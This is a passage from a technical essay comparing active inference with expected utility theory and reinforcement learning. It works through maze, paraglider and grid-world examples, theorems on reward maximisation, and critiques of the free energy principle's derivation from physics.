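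The simulated mouse missed this because it could consider only ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left arm" and "cue, then right arm". At the start, each of these two is worth 0, since the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The list didn't include "cue, then whichever arm it indicates". Kaelbling and colleagues' robot also maximises expected reward, but it chooses among plans whose later moves depend on what it observes, so it looks for information when that raises its expected reward.

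The active inference mouse had the same ten plans but went to the cue anyway, because it got a bonus for information. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* notes that the standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions and doesn't represent later choices that depend on what the agent sees. The maze therefore shows that a bonus for information can make up for a poor planning method, but it gives no reason to think that expected utility was the wrong thing to maximise.

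Friston and colleagues describe a similar game with three levers in *Sophisticated Inference*. One outer lever wins, the other loses, and the middle one reveals which is which. A player who has chosen an outer lever can't switch. They say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of fixed sequences, but a player who pulls the middle lever first and then the winning one will always win. Their paper's main contribution is an active inference agent that plans this way, by considering what it would believe after each possible observation.

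They also list "the value of information in economics" as another name for intrinsic value, but the two are different quantities. The perfect hail forecast, worth 12 points to the farmer, has an information content of about 0.5 in natural units. If she tripled her utilities, the forecast would be worth 36 points, and if she had already harvested, it would be worth nothing. Its information content would still be about 0.5 in both cases.

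An expected utility maximiser therefore already values information in the economist's sense. Ngo's map removes a separate reward for learning, which the agent would receive whether or not it could use what it learned. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this difference from approaches that only maximise reward, and they see it as an advantage that their agents look for more information than a task requires.

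In the second maze, by Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can leave an upper arm. One arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. Going to the cue first earns $1,000 for certain. Trying an arm at random also earns $1,000 on average: $2,000 if the guess is right, and nothing if it is wrong, because the agent recovers the loss with its second move. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the active inference agent goes to the cue, as most people would, while the agent that maximises expected reward picks its first move at random and so stays in the middle a quarter of the time.

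An agent that added up the rewards from both steps would never stay in the middle, since the best it could then do is a blind guess worth nothing on average. But it would be indifferent between the cue and the gamble. Kuhn says that economists call this risk neutrality, and that their standard way to model people who dislike risk is to use a utility function that rises more slowly as the amounts get larger. For instance, if utility is the square root of the winnings in thousands of dollars, the cue is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.71.

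Economists have used such functions since the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli considered a coin-tossing game in which the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every head until the first tail. The average prize is infinite, but nobody would pay a fortune to play. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the game is worth as much as a guaranteed $4.

Da Costa and colleagues concede much of this in an appendix. If one takes away $1 for staying in the middle and counts the loss as $1,001 instead of $1,000, the agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly like theirs. They object that such adjustments are arbitrary, because it isn't clear whether the loss should count as $1,001 or $1,005, and that in a complicated environment the choice could have unexpected effects. They would rather keep the true monetary reward and put the caution into the objective.

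It isn't clear that the active inference objective makes an agent cautious. Da Costa and colleagues attribute caution to the KL divergence, which penalises outcomes the agent strongly disprefers. But if log preferences equal rewards, losing $1,000 lowers the extrinsic value as much as winning $1,000 raises it. Suppose such an agent can see every outcome and has to choose between a sure $0 and a fair coin toss for plus or minus $1,000. The expected rewards are equal and the toss has more entropy, so the agent will take the toss. The designer has to give losses extra weight in the preference distribution to make the agent cautious, much as economists do with a utility function.

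### The paraglider

Kuhn adds his own example, which has one decision and no hidden states. A paraglider can climb one of two mountains, with a chasm between them. Mountain 1 is 1 km high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.6. Mountain 2 is 1.5 km high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.4. If she fails, she ends up in the chasm, at a height of 0.

The expected height is 0.6 km for both mountains. The entropy is also about 0.67 for both, because each climb has one outcome with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.4. An active inference agent whose log preferences are the heights therefore scores both climbs at about −1.27 and is indifferent. Kuhn gives the expected utility maximiser a utility equal to height raised to the power c. If c is 0.5, the expected utility is 0.6 for mountain 1 and about 0.49 for mountain 2, so a cautious paraglider takes the safer climb. If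 c is 2, the expected utility of mountain 2 rises to 0.9, and a paraglider who enjoys risk climbs that one. Kuhn concludes that expected utility can sometimes do better than active inference at things critics of expected utility ask for, such as caution.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only one of the agents is allowed to transform the heights. An active inference agent with the square root of the height as its log preference would also climb mountain 1. The example still shows that expected free energy alone doesn't make an agent cautious, which is enough to answer the argument from the second maze.

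### Utility with a cost of deliberation

Kuhn then tries to build a formal bridge between the two theories, using information-theoretic bounded rationality. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed an early version in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010). Their agent starts from a reference distribution p₀, which one can think of as what it would do without deliberating, and pays a cost for departing from it. It chooses the distribution q that maximises

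Σ_x q(x) U(x) − (1/β) D(q ‖ p₀).

The solution is q(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where a higher β means a smaller penalty on deliberation. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two jars before deliberating, and the jars' utilities are 1.1 and 1. With β = 1 it takes the better jar about 52% of the time, and with β = 50 about 99%. If there is no penalty on deliberation, the agent maximises expected utility.

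Kuhn applies the same formula to the states that follow an action. He takes the solution as the agent's preference distribution and assumes, as active inference does, that this distribution is the same for every action. Substituting it back gives an agent that picks the action whose predicted distribution over states has the lowest KL divergence from the preference distribution. In an MDP, this is equivalent to minimising expected free energy.

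The assumption is strong because the reference distribution in Kuhn's equations contains the predicted consequences of each action, so Z generally differs between actions and can't be dropped as a constant. The derivation works if the reference distribution is the same for every action, such as a uniform distribution over the states. With β = 1 and a uniform reference over the three cheeses, the penalty is about 1.10 for the certain cheddar and 0.41 for tunnel B. The net scores are roughly 0 and 0.59, so the mouse takes tunnel B, as the active inference mouse did.

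This makes the connection much less favourable to the original claim. The agent on Kuhn's side is penalised for predictable outcomes, and it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser only when that penalty goes to zero. The penalty is also hard to interpret as the effort of deliberation here, because taking the tunnel with one kind of cheese requires no more thought than taking the tunnel with two.

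In a POMDP, even the bounded agent and the active inference agent have different objectives. Kuhn finds that the bounded agent's objective is the expected free energy minus the ambiguity, which is the average entropy of observations given the states. The bounded agent therefore minimises only risk. Suppose it is equally likely to be hot or cold outside, and an agent with no preference about the reading can look at either a working thermometer or a broken one that displays "hot" or "cold" at random. Each has a 50% chance of reading "hot", so the bounded agent is indifferent between them. The active inference agent prefers the working thermometer by log 2, or about 0.69.

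### Preferences for any utility function

Defenders can reply that these examples depend on a narrow choice of preferences. Eli Sennesh made the general argument in a comment on Scott Alexander's 2018 post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*. He argued that preference distributions and utility functions are equivalent by the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that Friston often cites, provided only that the utility function doesn't grow so fast that tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate every decision. If he is right, the active inference paraglider can have any attitude to risk.

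For a finite list of outcomes, the exponential map gives a preference distribution for any utility function. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the exponentials may not have a finite sum. For example, a mouse that values n pieces of cheese at n, for every n, has no such distribution unless the theorist adds something to the map.

In the reply, Sennesh praises active inference for a principled trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but concedes that one first has to specify how concentrated the preferences are. This concentration is the multiplier from the table, which sets how much utility the agent will give up for a unit of information. The theorist has to choose it, so active inference doesn't settle the trade-off by itself.

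A second concession is about the mazes. If an active inference agent may have any preferences, then an expected utility maximiser may have any utility function, so Da Costa and colleagues can't object when someone counts a loss as $1,001.

Kuhn notes that the two theories' preference distributions match only if utility is a linear function of reward or if active inference allows each agent its own utility function. The second option seems to him hard to reconcile with a theory that is supposed to derive behaviour from physics, though he leaves the question for later work. Even a linear function doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because doubling the rewards can change which action minimises the divergence.

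Noisy observations restrict the preferences further. Champion and colleagues consider two hidden states and a sensor that identifies the state correctly 60% of the time. Suppose an agent wants the first observation with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Even if it could always put itself in the first state, it would get the first observation only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferences over states that would produce 0.8 and 0.2 gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities.

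The utilities of the two observations can differ by at most log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, while preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 would need a difference of 1.39. One therefore can't keep scaling up the utilities of observations until the agent maximises expected utility. This restriction applies only if an agent's preferences over states and observations must match, as the derivations connecting the different forms of expected free energy require. Champion and colleagues say that agents with preferences over just one of the two work perfectly well.

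Other critics doubt that the translation is worth completing. *The utilitarian brain* (*Cortex*, 2024) argues that fully reducing utility to the free energy principle would require unrealistic assumptions. It recommends identifying when information matters more to behaviour and when reward does, and it proposes a framework with separate factors for information and reward. It also claims that this framework can subsume any model based on the free energy principle.

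## Active inference and reinforcement learning

Reaching a reward often takes several actions, so whether active inference contains reinforcement learning depends on how an active inference agent plans beyond its first step.

### Strong preferences and long plans

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, by Lancelot Da Costa, Karl Friston and three co-authors, contains the main theorems. It considers problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, in which the agent already knows the reward of every state and the probability of every transition. It multiplies every reward by a number β, then uses the exponential map to turn the results into preferences C_β.

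If the agent can see the state, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions is

G = −β × (expected total reward) − (entropy of the future states) + constant.

As β goes to infinity (the zero-temperature limit in physics), entropy only breaks ties, as it does in a one-step problem, so the sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The same is true in a POMDP if the agent's inference is exact, meaning that its beliefs always follow Bayes' rule.

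In a finite problem, a large finite β is enough. With T steps and N states, the entropy can't exceed T log N, so if the best sequence's reward is at least δ higher than that of any worse one, any β above (T log N)/δ is enough. For 10 steps, 100 states and a gap of 0.1, that is about 460. The agent has to compare its options at a finite β because, if β were infinite, its preferences would give zero probability to every state except the best ones, and any plan that might pass through another state would have an infinite score.

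As in the T-maze, the best fixed sequence of actions may still be worse than the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues therefore use a stricter criterion, Bellman optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. They prove that the standard active inference scheme meets this criterion in the limit when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. The recursive scheme from *Sophisticated Inference* meets it for any finite number of steps.

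### The passage and the shelf

Suppose a mouse can climb onto a shelf with some crumbs or enter a passage that leads to a blue room or a red room with equal probability. The blue room has cheese on the left, and the red room has it on the right. The mouse knows all this and will see which room it has reached. After this first choice, it has only one more move, left or right. On the shelf, either move reaches the crumbs. The cheese is worth 1 and the crumbs are worth 0.6.

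Backward induction starts with the last move. The mouse should go left in the blue room and right in the red room, so each room is worth 1. That makes the passage worth 1 too. The shelf is worth 0.6, so the mouse should enter the passage.

A mouse that compares fixed sequences gets a different answer. "Passage, then left" finds the cheese only if the passage leads to the blue room, so it is worth 0.5, as is "passage, then right". Both sequences that begin with the shelf are worth 0.6, so the mouse climbs onto the shelf. It can make a new plan there, but the cheese is now out of reach. This happens because the passage has an uncertain result. If it always led to the blue room, the mouse could fix both moves in advance and lose nothing.

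The standard active inference scheme gives each sequence a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with the same action, and picks the action with the largest total. Each passage sequence has an entropy of log 2, so up to a common factor the passage gets 4 exp(0.5β) and the shelf gets 2 exp(0.6β). The passage has the larger total only if β is below about 6.93. The mouse therefore makes the right first move when its preferences are weak, because entropy adds to the weight of the passage sequences. It makes the wrong first move in the limit of large β, which the one-step theorem relies on.

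The sophisticated scheme scores an action by assuming that the agent will choose well afterwards:

G(a | s) = D(Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ C_β(s′)) + Σ_s′ Q(s′ | a, s) min_a′ G(a′ | s′).

Without the constants, the passage scores −β − log 2 and the shelf −0.6β, so this mouse enters the passage whatever β is. In other problems β has to be large, since the entropy could otherwise outweigh a difference in reward. In the limit of large β, the scheme picks the same actions as backward induction, except that it breaks ties in favour of entropy. The POMDP version also needs exact inference. The algorithm published by Friston and colleagues uses approximations to save computing time, so the reward it collects depends on how accurate those approximations are.

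This is a real containment result, with an explicit map and a proof that the map preserves the best actions. But it covers planning, whereas reinforcement learning is largely about agents that don't yet know the transitions or rewards. An active inference agent can learn these by updating a prior, but the theorems don't cover how quickly it would learn or how much reward it would lose while learning. The result also concerns the limit where information gain, the most distinctive part of active inference, can only break ties.

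### An agent that doesn't expect to learn

Wei works in the opposite direction. He takes expected free energy as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising it. In his belief MDP, the reward for an action is the expected log preference of the next observation plus the information gain I(b, a). While planning, the agent computes its next belief as

b′(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

This formula contains no observation. The agent updates its beliefs normally when it acts, but it plans as if it never will. Engineers call such planning open-loop. A Bayes-optimal policy, by contrast, takes into account everything the agent might observe later and what it would then do, and has the highest expected reward given the agent's beliefs. The reward and the way of planning can vary independently, which gives four kinds of agent:

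| | Reward only | Reward plus information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as if it won't observe anything | Naive planner | Standard active inference |
| Plans to use its observations | Bayes-optimal policy | Sophisticated active inference |

The naive planner undervalues observations because it doesn't plan to use them. Wei shows that the value it misses at each step is never negative and is at most

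R_max √(2 I(b, a)) / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and γ is the discount factor. The naive planner therefore loses little if there is little to learn. This makes information gain a plausible correction, because it rewards the agent for going where blind planning could be most mistaken.

His main theorem bounds the regret of the naive planner and of the standard active inference agent. Write ε for the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy, K for a limit on how much more often the other policies reach any situation than it does, and A for an error term that appears in both bounds. The regret of the naive planner is at most

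A + (K + 1) γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

and the bound for the active inference agent is lower by (K + 1) ε / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and R_max is 2, the bonus removes about 6% of the information term.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that A is no larger for the active inference agent than for the naive planner, which is part of what one would like to prove. Another is that the reward from using an observation outweighs the information the agent can then no longer gain. The information gain must also be at least 2 nats in every situation the policies reach. An observation with n possible values provides at most log n nats, so it needs at least eight values. The cue in the T-maze has two and provides at most 0.69 nats. Wei says that these assumptions are conservative and that many environments are easier. The theorem makes his interpretation precise, but it doesn't show that the bonus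 always helps, because even where the assumptions hold, a lower upper bound doesn't prove that an agent earns more.

On this interpretation, the bonus stands in for a benefit that the Bayes-optimal policy already counts. It can be a poor substitute, because it doesn't depend on what the information is worth. In Wei's version, which scores each step separately, the mouse that plans to go through the passage gets a bonus of log 2 for finding out which room it is in and another log 2 for finding out whether it has reached the cheese, for a total of about 1.39. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 gives the passage a score of 5 + 1.39 = 6.39 and the shelf 6, so the mouse makes the right choice. Multiplying them by 20 instead gives 11.39 and 12, so the mouse settles for 12 points of crumbs when it could have had 20 points of cheese. The mouse can also make the opposite mistake. With the original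 rewards but crumbs worth 1.2, the passage scores 1.89, so the mouse gives up the crumbs even though they are worth more than the cheese.

A sophisticated agent already plans to use its observations, so its expected reward includes the full value of information, and the information bonus I counts that value again. Wei concludes that one can no longer regard such an agent as approximating the Bayes-optimal policy. If λ multiplies the rewards, the agent in effect maximises reward plus I/λ, so the bonus disappears only as λ goes to infinity, which is the limit that Da Costa and colleagues use.

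Conversely, reinforcement learning contains active inference if rewards can depend directly on the agent's beliefs. Since 2010, POMDP researchers have studied an extension that allows this, the ρ-POMDP. They use it for tasks such as exploring an area, where the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Sophisticated active inference fits the definition of a ρ-POMDP, with negative expected free energy as the reward. But if the reward can be any function of the belief, the class is so broad that knowing that an agent belongs to it tells us little about the agent.

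### Control as inference

Active inference and reinforcement learning may both be special cases of control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a question about probability. Researchers assign higher probability to futures with more reward, usually in proportion to exp(reward), and then infer which actions the agent probably took. A naive version of this is too optimistic. An agent that assumes it will end up rich may infer that it bought a winning lottery ticket, and so buy a ticket even though most tickets lose.

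*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) derives several kinds of agent from this starting point. Its baseline is the variational free energy F[q] = D(q ‖ P), where q is a distribution over future states, observations, actions and unknown parameters θ, such as the layout of a maze. P is the agent's model of the future multiplied by its preferences. Minimising F alone is ordinary probabilistic inference, which the paper calls marginal inference.

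In earlier work, members of the same group had added extra factors to P, called epistemic priors, so that minimising the new free energy would also minimise expected free energy. These factors were awkward because they depended on q, the distribution the agent was still trying to find. The 2026 paper contains a proof that they amount to adding a few entropies:

F_new[q] = F[q] + Σ_t [2H(o_t | s_t, θ) − H(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t) − H(o_t | s_t)].

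The identity is exact. One copy of H(o_t | s_t, θ) is the ambiguity. Subtracting H(o_t | s_t) from the other copy gives the negative of the novelty, which here is the expected information about θ. The term for s_t rewards unpredictable transitions, as in the choice between cheddar and two soft cheeses.

Minimising this sum still isn't planning, because q can include lucky events that no policy could bring about. In 2024 Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had found a correction for this, which is to add the entropy of the actions given the states. Nuijten and colleagues combine the two corrections and put the resulting objectives in one table:

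| Objective | Added to F at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | nothing |
| Reward planning | H(a_t ∣ s_{t−1}) |
| Risk-minimising planning | H(a_t ∣ s_{t−1}) − H(s_t ∣ s_{t−1}, a_t) |
| Full active inference | H(a_t ∣ s_{t−1}) − H(s_t ∣ s_{t−1}, a_t) + 2H(o_t ∣ s_t, θ) − H(o_t ∣ s_t) |

The table shows precisely how the theories belong to one family. Active inference and reward planning can share the same model and preferences, and differ only in which entropies they add to the objective. Neither is a special case of the other in this table, because moving from one row to the next requires changing the objective.

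The row for reward planning needs a qualification. Nuijten and colleagues describe it as maximising expected reward, which is correct if q has to keep the model's transition probabilities. If q can change them with a penalty, as in the general theorem they use, the agent instead maximises the logarithm of the average of exp(total reward). This makes it risk-seeking. A fair coin toss for 0 or 2 is worth log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43, so the agent prefers it to a certain 1.2. With a multiplier λ on the rewards, the objective is (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)], which approaches the ordinary expected reward as λ goes to zero. Da Costa and colleagues' agent, which can't alter the transition probabilities, approaches maximising expected reward as its multiplier goes to infinity.

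### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the objectives in three small worlds whose layout or contents the agent doesn't know at first. In Frozen Lake it has to avoid holes in the ice, and it can switch permanently to a scanning mode that makes its sensors almost perfect. In RockSample it walks around a 4 × 4 grid with three rocks, each good or bad. It can check a rock from a distance, which gives one noisy reading, collect a rock for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World it looks for gold and has to avoid pits and a monster, and a scan sharpens its senses for a single step. They also included an earlier heuristic of their own that leaves out novelty. The averages are over 1,000 episodes:

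| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | RockSample, good rocks collected | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Reward planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
| Earlier heuristic | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

The heuristic does well in Frozen Lake because the scanning mode lowers ambiguity for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, checking a rock changes only what the agent knows, so only the agent that values novelty checks any. The others walk straight to the exit because an unchecked rock has a negative expected reward.

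These large differences don't show that active inference beats reward maximisation, because all the planners hold their beliefs about θ fixed while they plan. The reward planner ignores the rocks because it doesn't consider checking a rock and then collecting it only if the reading is good. A Bayes-optimal planner would consider that plan and check a rock whenever doing so raised its expected total reward. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper on solving POMDPs, but the comparison doesn't include a POMDP solver. The results fit Wei's account well, because the information bonus helps agents that don't plan to use what they learn.

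The method is also not guaranteed to converge. It adds some entropies and subtracts others, which have opposing effects on the calculation, so Nuijten and colleagues had to slow its updates by an amount they chose separately for each environment.

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) connect the two fields through distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its future reward and not just the average. They say that active inference has brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods, and that attempts to use it have mostly rediscovered familiar ways to encourage exploration. Their algorithm doesn't need a model of how the environment changes, and they report substantial improvements on a range of control tasks.

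The paper embeds a simplified version of active inference. It argues that replacing the predicted observations with the desired ones, a standard step in the theory, makes the observations independent of the hidden states, so the prior over actions depends only on how desirable the predicted observations are. The resulting objective has one term for learning the transitions, one for reaching desired observations and one for the entropy of the policy. The paper points out that this amounts to a known kind of model-based reinforcement learning. The objective has no separate term for information gain, the part of active inference that accounted for the difference in RockSample.

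### Where expected free energy comes from

Supporters of active inference often say that its interest in information follows from a single principle. Perception minimises variational free energy, so an agent that follows the principle should choose actions that will minimise free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that expected free energy is not the free energy of the future. They compare two averages over what the agent predicts after an action a, where C(o, s) is its preferred joint distribution of observations and states:

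free energy of the future = E[log Q(s | o) − log C(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[log Q(s | a) − log C(o, s)].

The free energy of the future, like variational free energy, contains the agent's belief after the observation, while expected free energy contains its belief before the observation. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain, so one can get expected free energy by subtracting information gain from the free energy of the future, but then the agent's interest in information is assumed rather than derived. Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, measured by the agent's preferences, so minimising it keeps surprise low. Expected free energy is usually a lower bound, so minimising it does not guarantee low surprise.

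"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" concludes that an agent that minimised the free energy of the future would avoid information. This conclusion depends on which part of C(o, s) is held fixed. Suppose the designer specifies preferences over observations, C(o), and inference is exact, so that C(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o). The free energy of the future is then −Σ_o Q(o | a) log C(o), which is the expected utility objective from Ngo's map with its sign changed. An agent that minimises it places no separate value on information, positive or negative. On this reading, extending free energy to the future in the obvious way gives expected utility maximisation, and active inference adds a bonus for learning.

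Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence of the predicted future from the desired one. It contains the same information gain but also rewards noise in observations. When inference is exact and preferences are over observations, it reduces to the risk term, so an agent that minimises it is indifferent between the two thermometers, like Kuhn's bounded agent.

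Champion and colleagues study a related difficulty, which they call the unification problem. Papers on active inference contain four formulas for expected free energy: risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over states plus ambiguity, information gain with extrinsic value, and a version with the entropy of states and an "expected energy". Champion and colleagues looked for one definition that yields all four and has its own justification, and they examined two candidates. Risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, but nobody has given a rigorous reason to start from it. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a justification, based on an agent that reaches its preferred states, but yields only two of the formulas.

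Starting from risk over observations also restricts what the agent can prefer, as in the 60% sensor example. In the version published in February 2026, Champion and colleagues add that the restriction disappears if the observations lose no information about the state.

Even then, "all four follow" overstates the result, because two of the formulas follow only as upper bounds on the others, and a bound can rank actions differently from the quantity it bounds. Suppose a mouse with that 60% sensor wants to be in the left room with probability 0.9. One action takes it there for certain and another with probability 0.75. Both actions have the same ambiguity, so the choice depends on risk. The risk over states is about 0.105 for the certain action and 0.092 for the uncertain one, so a mouse that uses the formula with this risk takes the uncertain action. The risk over observations is about 0.0008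 for the certain action and 0.0018 for the uncertain one, so a mouse that uses the formula with that risk takes the certain action. A theorem about one version of expected free energy may therefore fail for another.

Champion and colleagues end the published version with a unification that others have proposed. It is based on the free energy principle, in the special case of systems without random fluctuations.

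## The free energy principle as a theory of every agent

The translations so far start from an agent with utilities or rewards and look for an active inference agent that matches it. Some supporters of active inference instead argue that the free energy principle follows from physics and so describes every system that lasts, whatever theory its designers used. If they are right, the principle already covers reinforcement learning agents and AIXI, and nobody has to translate them one at a time.

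### From persistence to inference

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, summarise the argument. It starts with a system whose state x changes partly by fixed rules and partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

Suppose the system persists, in the sense that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed distribution p(x). For a fish, p is high for states in the water and almost zero for states on land. The surprise of a state is −log p(x). We can then split f into two parts. The first carries the system towards less surprising states and balances the noise, which would otherwise scatter it. The second, the solenoidal flow, moves it among equally surprising states. A marble in a bowl that somebody keeps shaking has the first kind of motion. It spends most of its time near the bottom, so the bottom is its least surprising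 place, and it rolls back there whenever the shaking throws it up the side.

The next step is to separate the system from its surroundings. Friston and colleagues define a thing by its Markov blanket, a set of states b that lies between the internal states μ and the external states η. For a bacterium in a pond, the obvious candidate is the membrane. Once one knows the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other:

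p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence.

Each state of the blanket has an average internal state and a distribution over external states that go with it. A theorist can pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding a belief q about the outside. The variational free energy is then

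F = −log p(b, μ) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b)).

If the belief is correct, the divergence is zero and the free energy equals the surprise. Internal and active states that move towards less surprise therefore also minimise free energy. One can describe the system as working out what is around it and acting to keep its observations unsurprising.

### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine the version that Friston published in 2013. They point out that papers on the principle define the blanket in two ways, and they prove that neither definition implies the other. Under one definition, the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary. The other is the statistical condition above. One of their examples has four variables, for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The inside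 and the outside never influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the senses and actions are held fixed. A similar correlation could arise in the pond if a warm current touched the membrane a minute ago and left both the cell and the nearby water warmer, even though the membrane has since cooled.

They also give a counterexample to the free energy lemma, the step that rewrites the system's motion in terms of free energy. Even where the lemma holds, the belief can be badly wrong. The equations restrict only how the divergence changes, so a cell whose belief about the water's temperature is always ten degrees too high satisfies them if a cell with an accurate belief does. Later versions of the principle attach the belief to the most likely internal state for a given state of the blanket. This avoids the counterexamples, but that internal state depends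 only on the blanket, so it isn't clear why the belief should belong to the inside of the system.

In reply to an early version of the critique, Friston and colleagues accept some of its observations but deny that any of them refutes the principle. They say the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, and concede that early papers didn't make this explicit. They treat the possible gap between q and the correct distribution as the difference between approximate and exact inference. This reply protects the mathematics by applying the principle to fewer systems, since persisting is no longer enough for a system to qualify.

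In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) investigated how many systems remain by studying some of the simplest, which are linear and have weakly connected parts. They found that the conditions on the blanket and the solenoidal flow hold only in a narrow class of these systems, where the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things rarely interact with their surroundings this way. A plant, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

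Aguilera and colleagues also found that the free energy gradient describes an average over many histories, which may be a poor guide to what one system does. In one two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a point of rest while the average flow points away from it. They compare this to the claim that a population maximises, on average, the number of genes it passes on. Even if that is true, a biologist can't use it to predict what a particular animal will do next.

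Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow but argue that the critics misinterpret surprise and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepts most of the derivations and conjectures that a version based on whole trajectories would restore the principle's explanatory power. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle's scope by arguing that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have Markov blankets. These are "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. They may suit things with changing boundaries, such as candle flames, but if nearly everything has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish agents from other things.

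A later exchange is about whether the description is literally true. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, compares it to an astronomer's treatment of the moon as a sphere, which involves no approximation at the scale of orbits. He says that a description of the activity of populations of neurons as inference can be exact in the same way. Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees but adds that the exactness depends on idealised conditions, just as Galileo's ball, after rolling into a hollow, climbs to its original height only if there is no friction or air resistance.

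### Preferences derived from behaviour

Da Costa and colleagues have a shorter argument in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, which needs neither a steady state nor the statistical condition on the blanket. It makes three assumptions:

1. The agent and its environment change together as a random process, which one can divide into external states s, observations o and actions a.
2. The agent is "precise", which means that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does.
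3. The possible histories are countable, as they are with finitely many states and steps.

They justify the second assumption by noting that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, and they expect that a limiting argument could remove the third. The proof begins with the surprise of an action, given the agent's past h. By the rules of probability,

−log P(a | h) = E[log P(s | a, h) − log P(s, o | h)] + E[log P(o | s, a, h) − log P(a | s, o, h)],

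where E is the average over what may happen with action a. Because s determines both o and a, the probabilities in the last bracket are all 1, their logarithms are 0, and the bracket disappears. Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences. What remains is then the expected free energy, so the agent is more likely to take actions for which this is low. They conclude that any behaviour that meets the assumptions minimises risk and ambiguity.

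The result depends heavily on this interpretation of preferences, because P(s, o | h) is the probability of what will happen, averaged over everything the agent might do. Suppose a mouse takes the left tunnel nine times in ten, although a cat lives there, and its paw prints show which way it went. The left tunnel has an expected free energy of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, and the right tunnel has −log 0.1, or about 2.30. By this definition, the mouse prefers the tunnel with the cat. If its habits changed, its preferences would too, much as the reward R_π matches whatever the robot vacuum does.

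The assumptions also make the ambiguity zero for every action, because the external states determine the observations. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an agent would prefer actions that lead to less ambiguous observations, such as looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference universal because any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. In simulations such as the T-maze, however, the designer specifies the preferences in advance. This makes the model testable, but it means the preferences aren't derived from the physics.

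### A default theory for alignment

Roman Leventov brought the argument from physics to the alignment forums. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, he writes that a physical theory of agency such as the free energy principle holds in the general case and "should be the default assumption". Under that theory's definition, almost anything counts as an agent, including graphics chips, successive generations of a language model, and an agent's environment, for which the agent is the environment. Leventov wants to study how much agency each has.

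He allows other formalisms where they model a system better, and describes three such cases. The system may exist in a world with different physics, such as a simulation or a game of chess. It may be unable to rewire itself to suit its environment. Or something larger may control its behaviour, as the rules of a game do, in which case game theory may predict the players' behaviour better.

Leventov says that the second exception is extremely common in AI, where agents can almost never change their own source code. It therefore nearly always applies to the systems that alignment researchers most want to understand. He adds that nearly any agent can be treated as diverging from the physical theory to some extent, but he leaves open how much this matters.

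In *The two conceptions of active inference*, Leventov argues that people often confuse two meanings of "active inference". The first is an architecture for building agents, which engineers can compare with reinforcement learning on a particular task and may find worse. Active inference is also a theory of agency that describes what all agents are and the ideal they should aim for. Under this theory, people trivially conform to active inference because they are agents, but this doesn't settle whether their brains use the architecture.

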